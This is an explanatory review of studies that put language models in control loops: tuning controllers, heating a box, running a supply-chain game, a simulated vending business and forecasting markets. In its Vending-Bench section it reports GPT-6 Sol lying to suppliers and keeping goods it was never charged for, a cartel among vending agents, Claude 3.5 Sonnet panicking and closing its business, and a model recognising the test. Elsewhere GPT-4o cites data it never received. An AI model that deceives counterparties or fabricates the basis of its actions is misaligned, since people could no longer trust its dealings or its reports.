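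Heavy damping was harder than light damping for all six models, which surprised the researchers because lightly damped systems swing more. The five-second limit may explain this, because a heavily damped part moves slowly and a cautious controller may not get it to the target in time.

Qwen's main problem was that its designs were too cautious. On systems with four or more parts, Zhou and colleagues found that its median proportional gain was 8, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. If a part is held by a spring of stiffness 6 (roughly that of the first part in the benchmark's worked example), the proportional term alone brings it to 5·Kp/(Kp + 6), which is 2.9 with Qwen's gain and 4.6 with GPT-5.5's. The integral term then has to make up the rest before the final second. Only 0.2 per cent of Qwen's designs became unstable, but 68.3 per cent ended too far from the target. GPT-5.5 could use strong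 gains because it capped the controller's output in 98 per cent of its designs, while Qwen did so in 21 per cent.

Both models wrote working code and used the right kinds of controller, so the gap between them came from how well they chose numbers to suit the system. Feedback from earlier attempts didn't close it, since GPT-5.5's gains on its first attempt were already larger than Qwen's on its third. The models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks with sliding mode controllers, which use the system's equations to push it onto a chosen path towards the target, and 63.0 per cent of the PID tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sliding mode template supplies more of the algebra, whereas PID gains have to be found by trial and error.

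Training can teach some of this search. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 599 records of controller tuning, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher. One version learned to write the new controller with a short justification. Another also learned the reasoning that led from the observed response to the change. Under easier rules, with ten attempts and a 5 per cent tolerance, the version trained on the reasoning passed 54 to 69 per cent of tests for each number of parts. The other version passed half the tests with one part and fewer than 5 per cent with three or more. As with the explanations in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the model seems to have learned something from the reasoning that the finished answers left out, although the training texts with reasoning were also longer.

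CoDyControlBench compares the models only with one another, not with a human engineer or a standard tuning program. *AgenticControl* (2025) does compare its language models with a classical method, the linear quadratic regulator, which calculates the gains that minimise a chosen penalty on error and effort. On the task of keeping two linked poles upright, the gains found by the language models settled the poles faster and with less effort than the regulator did. A different penalty might have changed that result. The models also needed many rounds of simulation, about 50 for the DeepSeek models and about 120 for two others, and Gemma2-27B never met the targets.

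*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) used a language model in a search for programs that balance a pendulum from ten difficult starting positions. The programs it found lasted the full 500 steps from all ten, while a PID controller averaged 327.9. But one of the searches started from that PID controller, and a well-tuned one would probably have lasted longer.

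A model can also design a controller without any trial runs. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write out the weights of small neural networks for standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The networks beat ones trained by reinforcement learning in four of five exercises, but those had completed only 100,000 steps of training that ran to at least five million. Claude also repaired a network that had never got its car up a hill, raising its success rate to 100 per cent with a single edit. According to Kundu, all these networks implement textbook controllers. Claude may well have recalled the controllers, though it still had to adapt them to the exercises and translate them into weights.

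### Choosing the heater setting every minute

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) put language models in direct control of the temperature in a box measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, with a heater and a fan. They describe the box with a heat-balance equation:

dT/dt = H/(ρVC) − F(T − T_out)/V

T is the temperature inside and T_out the temperature outside. H is the heating power, F the flow of air through the fan, V the volume of the box, ρ the density of air, and C the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. The heat in the box is a stock that the heater adds to and the fan removes from. The fan removes heat faster when the box is warmer, and can't cool it below the outside temperature. The equation assumes that the heater and fan take effect immediately and that no heat escapes while the fan is off.

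With the heater's and fan's rated power, the equation predicted real measurements badly, so the researchers estimated more realistic values. Their printed forecasts fit this rule for one-minute steps:

T(t+1) ≈ T(t) + 0.26h − 0.038f·(T(t) − T_out)

Here h is the heater setting, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 when the fan is on and 0 when it is off. At full power, the heater takes about four minutes to warm the box by one degree.

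The models had to make the box's temperature follow a changing target for about 360 minutes. Every 60 seconds, a model received the current temperature, the outside temperature and the target. It returned a heater setting, a fan command and a short explanation. In the prompt, the models were told that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, and were advised to use smaller settings for smaller errors. The box in these runs appears to have been simulated.

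Qwen-3 (14 billion parameters) did best, missing the target temperature by 0.086 °C on average. GPT-4o and Mistral (7 billion) also stayed within one degree on average, though Mistral lagged the target by 15 to 20 minutes. Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-3 (1 billion) left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

In two further conditions, the prompt told the models to prioritize minimal use of either the heater or the fan over accuracy. Qwen-3's accuracy barely dropped, with average errors of 0.098 °C and 0.104 °C. When told to minimize heater use, Mistral almost stopped using the heater, and its error rose to 6.5 °C. Gemma-3 used the heater more despite the same instruction, which reduced its error. Phi-4 Mini's error fell when it was told to minimize fan use, apparently because relying almost entirely on the heater made the task simpler. A lower error in this experiment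 is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the box.

GPT-4o had trouble cooling the box when it was supposed to spare the fan, and one of its printed explanations suggests why. With the box at 25 °C and both the target and the outside air at 20 °C, it left the fan off so that the box would cool naturally. But in the heat-balance equation, no heat escapes while the fan is off, so the box would stay at 25 °C. If the runs used the equation unchanged, GPT-4o was relying on a fact that holds for warm boxes in general but not for this one. It could have noticed this only from the temperatures that followed its actions.

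None of the five is a 2026 frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what the best current models would do.

### The reasons that the models gave

Østensen and colleagues also classified the explanations by whether the model got the effects of the heater and fan right, acted in line with its explanation, and explained more than the direction of the correction. Other criteria were how well the model connected those effects with the goal and whether it took past actions and future temperatures into account. The table paraphrases some explanations from the runs with no priority on sparing the heater or fan.

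| Model | Box and target | Heater and fan | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 23.6 °C, target 26.8 °C | 0, on | The fan has to be on to raise the temperature |
| Phi-4 Mini | 25 °C, target 20 °C | 1.00, off | More heating will reduce the temperature |
| Mistral | 25 °C, target 30 °C | 0.10, off | The heater should warm the box gradually |
| Qwen-3 | 25 °C, target 30 °C | 0.80, off | The error is large, so a high setting is right |

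Gemma-3 regularly confused the effects of the heater and the fan, and Phi-4 Mini occasionally did. The prompt stated these effects correctly, but the smallest models failed to apply that information, so inexperience with heated boxes can't fully explain their errors.

Mistral's answer in the table has the right direction but is too small. At a setting of 0.10, the box would need more than three hours to warm by five degrees, compared with about 24 minutes at Qwen-3's setting. Qwen3.5 made the same kind of mistake in CoDyControlBench, where its gains were too weak. In both cases, the model needed a number specific to that loop, like k for the water tank.

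Mistral's failure with the heater priority is harder to classify. Østensen and colleagues think it was trying to warm the box with the fan. But in one printed example, when the box was three degrees too cold, Mistral wrote that it was turning on the fan "to reduce the temperature". This describes the fan's effect correctly, but the box needed warming. Mistral then wrote that such a large error called for stronger action, which made the cooling worse.

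Across the five models, those with better explanations tended to control the box more accurately, but this did not hold for the best two. GPT-4o's explanations referred most often to overshoot and later temperatures, but Qwen-3 controlled the box more accurately.

Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations may not be the real causes of their actions. They rate the two largest models as always consistent, but in one of their own examples GPT-4o proposes reducing the heater to zero while its plan starts with the heater at half power. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) report a clearer case in *Large Language Models for Control*. GPT-4o was supposed to warm a box by 2.6 °C using records from an earlier experiment, but the lookup failed. The model set the heater to 0.75, turned on the fan, and cited historical data it had never received.

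### A simulator to consult

A model that can't work out the effect of its actions might try them in a simulator first. Østensen and colleagues gave Qwen-3 and GPT-4o a tool that took a plan of ten one-minute actions and returned the predicted temperatures, the final error and a cost. They compared the temperature curves but did not give average errors. Without the tool, Qwen-3's plans often overshot or undershot the target, and the fan ran for long periods. With the tool, the temperature was steadier and the model used less heat.

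In a printed example of GPT-4o using the tool, the box was at 26.85 °C and the target was due to reach 27.00 °C ten minutes later. GPT-4o first tried running the heater at about half power with the fan off, and the simulator predicted a result 1.06 °C too warm. It then tried leaving the fan on throughout, and the predicted result was 1.55 °C too cold. According to GPT-4o's output, the plan it finally chose would end 0.34 °C too warm.

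The first trial provided enough information for a much better plan. It showed that half power warms the box by 0.13 °C a minute, and the target required only 0.015 °C a minute. Setting the heater to about 0.06 and leaving the fan off would have kept the box almost exactly on target. In this example, at least, GPT-4o used the simulator to check guesses and didn't work out the rule from its results.

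In a real box of the same size with a live plant inside, simulators helped less. Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-4o alone, with a database of earlier experiments, and with several prediction models. They found that GPT-4o could follow the target without tools, and that the tools mostly changed how it used the heater and fan. The database and one of the prediction models gave the lowest average errors, but GPT-4o with no tools came close when told to use the fan sparingly. Some versions with a prediction model still swung above and below the target after reaching it.

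The two results may differ because the forecasts differed in quality. If Østensen and colleagues ran the box and the tool on the same equation, the tool's forecasts were exact, which no simulator of a real box can match. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), which used the same type of box, the prediction models that had learned from measurements made larger errors once the temperature rose above the range of their training data.

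### Classical rivals and changed conditions

The same work compares GPT-4o with model predictive control, a classical method. At each step, this method uses a prediction model to find the best series of actions over the next few steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new measurement. GPT-4o with a simulator works similarly, but it guesses candidate plans instead of calculating the best one. Østensen and colleagues summarise the earlier results as showing that language models perform about as well as model predictive control and reinforcement learning.

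Qwen-3's error of 0.086 °C is hard to judge because no classical controller was run on the same task. The simulated box is easy to control. For a higher target, the one-minute rule gives the required heater setting directly as (target − T)/0.26, and this works at every step unless the target rises faster than the heater can warm the box. Qwen-3 deserves some credit for doing well without that rule, but the formula would probably have produced a smaller error.

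Language models might have a bigger advantage when conditions change after a conventional controller is trained. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna manage a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season. Each day, the model could water the field, apply one of three nutrients or do nothing. Copies of it in separate roles summarised the measurements, proposed an action, checked the amount and evaluated the result, while ordinary software blocked invalid actions. The study compared this system with a reinforcement learning policy trained for about a million steps with one year's weather, at one location and on one soil. After that training, the researchers changed the weather, location and soil.

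| | Yield, same conditions | Irrigation, same conditions | Yield, changed conditions | Irrigation, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna agents | 4,152 kg/ha | 21 cm | 6,519 kg/ha | 28.5 cm |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,976 kg/ha | 141 cm | 110 kg/ha | 113 cm |

In the conditions it was trained on, the policy clearly outperformed the agents, though it used far more water and fertiliser. In other conditions, its crop almost failed. Much of that difference probably comes from the policy's narrow training, and one trained on many climates and soils might have done better. Kaushik and colleagues also don't report the spread across repeated runs. Still, the experiment shows a current model acting sensibly in a long feedback loop without training on the task. For example, after one application raised the available potassium from 0.138 to 1.284, the agents didn't add more and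 turned to nitrogen, which was running low. The software encouraged this by making the evaluation of past actions a separate step.

Another way to deal with changed physics is to train networks on control data. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) tests networks of the same general type as language models on carts that must swing up and balance a pole. The masses and pole lengths vary, and each training example shows 50 steps without any force on the cart, followed by an expert's response. The networks might work out the masses and length from those steps, but part of their success must come from control strategies that suit many carts, because late in training they could stabilise some systems after seeing only a single step.

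In the wheat simulation, watering made the soil wetter, as any farming manual would say it does. A reversed or delayed effect would better test whether a model learns from the loop it is in. The researchers could swap the heater and fan controls, or show the model temperatures that are ten minutes old. With that delay, the stability condition for the water tank would limit the heater to roughly 0.6 of full power per degree of error. Without a delay, the limit is so high that the heater reaches full power first. Østensen and colleagues ran neither test, and Qwen-3's steady control of a box that responds at once doesn't show that it would wait for one that responds slowly.

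## Supply chains and shops where actions take effect late

A shop may wait weeks for the goods it orders, whereas the heated box responded to a new setting within a minute. The shop has to place several more orders before it sees how the first one affected its stock. Business schools have long taught this problem with a game from the 1960s, and researchers now have language models play it.

### The Beer Game

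Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see only the orders that reach them, and the players may not talk to each other. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes to its models a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A player pays 0.50 a week for each case in stock and 1.00 a week for each case of backlog, which is beer the player owes but can't yet deliver. In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

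Suppose a retailer wants 12 cases of beer on the shelf and has 12, with four more arriving in each of the next three weeks. Customers now start to buy eight cases a week. For simplicity, the wholesaler never runs out.

A retailer that forgets its earlier orders will order what customers bought this week plus any shortfall on the shelf. A careful retailer also counts the goods already on order. If it sells eight cases a week and deliveries take three weeks, it wants 24 cases on the way and 12 on the shelf, so it orders enough to bring the total to 36.

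| Week | Forgetful: stock | Forgetful: order | Careful: stock | Careful: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The forgetful retailer keeps reordering the same missing cases. In week 2 the shelf is eight cases short, and the retailer orders all eight on top of the week's sales, although last week's order already included four of them. The surplus starts arriving in week 5. The retailer then stops ordering for four weeks, runs out of beer in week 12 and orders 24 cases in week 13.

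The shelf's deviation from 12 follows the same equation as the water tank with a late gauge, with k = 1 and a delay of two steps. The stability limit for that delay is about 0.62, so the swings would grow without end if the retailer could send beer back. They would die out if the retailer ordered only half of what the shelf lacked each week, because k would then be 0.5.

Customers bought eight cases every week, but the wholesaler received orders for 12, 16, 20, 16, 8 and then no cases. A wholesaler with the same habit would pass even larger swings up the chain, which is the bullwhip effect. The careful retailer's single order of 20 is correct, but a wholesaler who mistakes it for the new level of sales will also order far too much.

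### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the costs with those of 12 student groups at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 people in total. The table gives average total costs for 20-week games. In some games, a central program sent every firm that week's customer purchases, or each firm had a spending limit.

| Model | No help | Customer demand shared | Spending limit | Both |
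|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The students' average cost was 3,207, so Qwen's cost with both kinds of help was 80 per cent lower. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the cost by 70 per cent, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with the newer Llama 4 Maverick cut it by 82 per cent. Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than anything else they varied.

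The student average makes the models look better than they should, though. Long and colleagues excluded one group with a cost of 208,920 as an anomaly, but four of the other eleven groups still had costs between 4,700 and 8,800, which raised the average. The median group had a cost of 1,735. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick without help did worse than the median group, and the best student group, at 695.5, did slightly better than Qwen without help. The students also played the ordinary game, in which only the retailer knows what customers buy, so the fairest comparison is with the models that had no help.

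It's somewhat unclear which model did so well. Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B throughout their discussion but label its rows in their detailed results Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. This matters because they credit the newer models' success to reasoning, and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct isn't a reasoning model.

Costs also varied widely when the same model replayed the same game. Long and colleagues put the standard deviation at 13 to 46 per cent of the mean and attribute this range to earlier models. But in their detailed figures, the 13 per cent belongs to GPT-4o mini, whose costs were consistently high, and the 46 per cent to Llama 4 Maverick, a newer model. In longer games of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 runs but reached 8,644 in the worst run. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

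### Why identical games turn out differently

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues also compare the same week across repeated games with the same model, prompt and customers. Write q(k,t) for the order of firm k in week t, counting up from the retailer, and Var for the variance across games. Agent bullwhip occurs when

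Var q(k,t) > Var q(k−1,t) or Var q(k,t+1) > Var q(k,t).

The differences between runs grow from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. Across 30 games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely.

If customers also behave differently from game to game, the variance has two parts:

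Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

D is the sequence of customer purchases. The first part measures how much a firm's average order depends on those purchases. The second is the variation in orders that remains when customer purchases are identical. Long and colleagues use the term "decision bullwhip" for the growth of this variation up the chain. They isolated it by having customers buy exactly four cases every week. The models' orders still varied between games, most of all at the upper end of the chain.

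Random errors grow in this way even if every firm counts its goods on order correctly. Suppose a retailer orders two cases too many by chance. Next week those two cases are on the way, so it orders two too few. The wholesaler sees a rise and then a fall, adjusts its forecast each time and sends larger changes to the distributor. Long and colleagues analyse a simplified chain of such firms and prove that each firm multiplies the variance it receives by at least

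Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

Here λ is the weight a firm's forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of forecast sales it wants to cover. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6. If all four firms make random errors of the same size, the factory's orders have at least 28 times the variance of the retailer's. The formula shows that the chain's structure is enough to turn small inconsistencies into large ones, though Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the formula.

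A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the games varied as much as before. Taking the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy rather than from incidental randomness, because the models overreact to backlogs or neglect goods on order.

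That can't be the whole explanation, because a consistently wrong policy would produce the same wrong orders in every game. Some randomness must remain after the vote, for instance when two order sizes are about equally popular, and the loop then amplifies it. In a chain with the forgetful retailer, a small difference between two games grows by about 15 per cent a week, or roughly seventeenfold in twenty weeks. Voting can reduce the initial difference, but it doesn't change how fast that difference grows.

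### Order limits, shared data and practice

When a firm runs out of beer and the model tries to place a huge order, a spending limit reduces the order, so the firms further up the supply chain never see a false signal of high demand. The limit lowered costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, whose variation between runs fell from 46 to 37 per cent of the mean. Qwen's costs fell by only 3 per cent in the 20-week game, but by 22 per cent in the 25-week game, where mistakes have longer to build up. Its variation in the longer game fell from 26 to 12 per cent.

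The limit can work without the model understanding the delay any better, but someone else has to understand the demand to set it. In the 25-week test, Long and colleagues set it at twice the total customer demand, which a real firm learns only afterwards. They acknowledge that a limit can be too loose to help or so tight that a firm can't respond to a real rise in sales.

Sharing the customers' current purchases removes a different problem, because the upper firms no longer have to guess demand from distorted orders. Every model in the cost table improved with this information. Adding more didn't always help. When the central program also supplied five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 per cent, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about inventory positions or goods on order brought little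 benefit and often made the bullwhip worse. The careful retailer's advantage comes entirely from taking goods on order into account, so these models seem to have lacked a reliable way to use that information.

The wording of the goal also affected costs. Asking for a low weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of low total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 per cent. Long and colleagues call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their figures the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent. A model with a stable understanding of the game shouldn't be so sensitive to a paraphrase.

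Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen-3 4B to play all four roles. At each training step, they simulated a group of games and compared every order with those the same firm placed in the same week of the other games. The comparison added up the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game, so an order could get credit or blame for effects that appeared weeks later. Training made orders followed by lower costs more likely. Customer demand in training was random, with a different average in each game, while the final test used the standard jump in demand from four to eight.

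| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks, 30 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1,585 | 952 |
| Most expensive run | 2,847 | 1,353 |
| Variation relative to the mean | 26% | 13% |

Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs produced a chain that did worse than untrained Qwen and still placed extreme orders. Long and colleagues infer that the models need feedback on the costs of the whole chain. Yet the best version of the successful training also judged each order by the firm's own later costs. The clearer difference is that the successful training used one shared model that played all four positions, so each copy had been trained on how its neighbours would respond.

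This is good evidence that a language model can learn through practice to handle a delay of several weeks. It's weaker evidence about transfer, which was already uncertain for bandits and puzzles, because the delays and the four firms stayed the same between training and test and only the customers changed.

### Whether models count what they have ordered

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models account for goods they have ordered but not yet received. It compared "shallow" reasoners, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with "deep" ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each week, customers bought a random number of cases between zero and eight. This range never changed, so a run of high sales was no reason to expect high sales to continue. Each arrangement of models played 32 games of 20 weeks.

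A case on the way should reduce a player's next order by as much as a case on the shelf. Jiang and colleagues estimated both effects from the models' orders and found that a case on the way reduced the next order by less in every condition. Earlier studies had found the same bias in human players.

All the teams produced a bullwhip effect. Deep reasoning lowered the average variance of orders from 39 to 29 for DeepSeek and from 58 to 31 for GPT, but hardly changed how strongly the variance grew along the chain. A simple formula that subtracted incoming shipments from each order produced no significant bullwhip effect. Avoiding the effect takes a few lines of arithmetic, which all these models could presumably do if asked.

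Jiang and colleagues also gave the deep model to one firm and the shallow model to the other three. When the deep model ran the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that firm's costs fell, but the whole chain cost more than with four shallow models. They describe this as self-interest combined with short-sightedness. The self-interest follows from the goal in their version, which was to minimise one's own costs. But better reasoning from a distorted order can also make the next order worse for everyone else. When all four firms could see one another's stock and backlog, orders varied less, and four deep models with this information had the lowest total cost.

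Being good at a single stocking decision doesn't help much with a series of linked ones. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory problems. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock for one day and throws away whatever is left, so today's order has no effect on tomorrow's stock. People tend to order too close to the average demand. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that completely avoided this bias, but it had the strongest bullwhip effect of the five in the Beer Game. The standard deviation of its orders grew 19-fold and 29-fold in the two comparisons the paper reports.

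Their tasks included both fixed and random delivery times. GPT-4o had the second-lowest cost in the Beer Game, where deliveries always took the same time. When delivery times were random, it had the highest average cost of the five models, at 1,090, against 332 for GPT-4.1. The tasks differed in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the random delay, but they show that a model can do well in the Beer Game and poorly on another inventory problem.

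Language models resemble human players only in some respects. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models to repeat nine published experiments on business decisions, including a Beer Game study of whether sharing inventory information reduces order swings. The models often reproduced the published effects, but their answers were distributed differently from people's, partly because they differed in how much they varied. Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, but Jiang and colleagues' figures show the same mismatch with newer models. The typical human team's orders were about as variable as those of the shallow models, but the human averages ran into the thousands because a few teams ordered wildly. Those few teams account for most of the cost in a supply chain, so a model that imitates the typical player can still be a poor guide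 to the risk.

### Recall and other shortcuts

The Beer Game is famous, and textbooks advise players to count goods on order. A model that plays well may therefore be remembering an answer instead of working out what the delay does. Long and colleagues made remembering easy, because their printed prompt opens by telling the model that it is the retailer in the Beer Distribution Game. Their main test also used the game's standard jump in demand from four to eight cases, so a model that recognised the game could expect the jump before it happened.

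Memory of the script can't explain the models' results in Jiang and colleagues' games, where customers' purchases were random. The models still gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received, though text about this mistake has been available for decades. These failures are easier to interpret than the successes, and they suggest that a model may know the advice about goods on order without applying it.

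A retailer can also keep its cost low through a shortcut that involves neither memory nor reasoning about delay. If the retailer in the worked example orders the same eight cases its customers order each week, its stock falls from 12 to zero in three weeks and stays there, with no backlog. Over ten weeks this costs 6, compared with 48 for the careful retailer and 78 for the forgetful one. Copying works because the starting stock happens to last exactly until the first of these orders arrives. With a longer delay, it would leave a permanent backlog. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o information about its partners. Its bullwhip almost disappeared, which they attribute to the model imitating its partners' orders.

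These objections most affect Qwen's low cost without help, which could reflect recall, copying or a correct account of the delay. Qwen improved after training, so text alone had evidently not given it the better policy, but from then on the loop was part of its training. Jiang and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate their models' reasoning from the effects of undisclosed training.

### A year with a vending machine

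*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, gives a language model a simulated vending machine to run. The stock it orders goes on sale only after the goods arrive and another program loads them into the machine.

In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before the goods had arrived, so its instructions to load the machine failed. Waiting would have solved the problem. Instead, the model looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent emails about a system failure and announced that it was closing the business. It later complained about unauthorized fees charged after the closure. Each alarmed message also became part of the text that the model read next, which can cause further trouble in long runs.

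Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the shop harder to run. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. It owes $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay. It has to find suppliers on the internet, negotiate by email, have the goods sent to a storage room and move them to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Deliveries can be late, some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. One year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model has tools for notes and reminders, which should help it keep track of outstanding orders.

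Later failures were less dramatic. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, only to find that the supplier had closed. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can. A firm that overpays for stock learns of its mistake only after spending the money, when the goods fail to sell at a profit.

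Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average final balance of just over $8,000. By 24 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also compares three new models with their predecessors:

| New model | Final balance | Predecessor | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
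| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, while the older Grok 4.3 made only $35. Newer models didn't always earn more, as Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. With only about half a dozen runs per model, small differences mean little. Even large ones are hard to attribute to reasoning about delay. Andon Labs says the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and find goods at low prices, which can make up for many badly timed orders. Some of the money also came from misconduct. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for.

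The Arena version adds competition to the loop. Several models run machines at the same location, so one model's prices affect what the others can sell. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, but its average balance was $10,530, about $3,900 less than when it had the location to itself.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report from November, relays a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2 running the simulated shop. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a reference price, basic sales and a sensitivity to price, but it came only twelfth. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Remembering how the simulation worked wasn't enough for it to run the shop well, and the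 suspicion that came with the memory may have hurt its performance.

Andon Labs has since moved on to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up a business and try to make a profit from it. One listed venture, Santa Picked Up, had four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so the losses may not be due to poor decisions. But a new business may get little feedback from a real market, and four sales are hardly enough for a model to learn which of its earlier actions worked.

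*AutoVend* (2026) compares five language models with an ordinary stock-control program that follows fixed inventory rules. Its agents run a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pay for every visit to restock one, so they have to decide when a trip is worth the cost. Four of the five models did worse than the program, which a ranking of the models alone would not have shown.

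## Markets whose prices depend on the forecasts

In a financial market, people who expect a share to rise buy it, and their buying raises the price. A vending machine's sales have no such loop, because they depend on its stock and prices rather than on what its operator expects to sell. Economists study the market loop with learning-to-forecast experiments, in which participants see past prices and forecast a future one, and a formula turns their average forecast into the actual price. Participants don't trade, and they earn more for more accurate forecasts. When language models replace the participants, their forecasts change the prices they are predicting. Park's models could not do this because they were tested on old stock prices.

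### Two markets that differ in one sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two kinds of market. With f for the average forecast and p for the resulting price, and leaving out a small random term, the rules are

p = (20/21)(f + 3) for positive feedback,

p = (20/21)(123 − f) for negative feedback.

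The first resembles a share market, where optimism raises prices. The second resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest lowers the price. A forecast of 60 comes true in both, so 60 is their fixed point.

Suppose all the participants forecast 50 in the first round. After that, they might repeat the last price, follow the trend by adding 0.67 times the latest price change to the last price, or average the last price with their own last forecast. The table gives the resulting prices.

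| Round | Last price, positive | Last price, negative | Trend, positive | Trend, negative | Average, positive | Average, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 69.5 | 50.5 | 69.5 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 51.4 | 68.6 | 51.7 | 80.5 | 50.9 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 21.6 | 51.1 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 53.4 | 134 | 51.4 | 60.0 |

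If everyone forecasts the last price, the price's distance from 60 shrinks by one twenty-first per round in both markets, and takes 48 rounds to fall below one unit. The price rises slowly towards 60 in the positive market and alternates between above and below 60 in the negative one. In terms of the water tank without delay, k is about 0.05 in the positive market and 1.95 in the negative one, just under the limit of 2.

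In the positive market, a trend-follower is often right because the others follow the trend too. Following the trend brings this market to 60 faster, and the price swings grow only if people add more than 1.05 times the latest price change when they forecast. In the negative market, adding as little as a fortieth of the change makes the swings grow. Participants there soon learn that trends are useless, and those who average their forecasts with the prices settle almost immediately.

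The human experiment had 78 participants in 13 markets of six, according to an earlier report, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). Prices converged quickly under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they fluctuated widely and often stayed away from 60 for a long time.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they queried in the spring of 2024. Six copies of a model forecast prices for 50 rounds. Each copy always saw the full history of prices and of its own forecasts. The researchers varied its "memory", meaning how many of its earlier answers, with the reasoning in them, it could also read.

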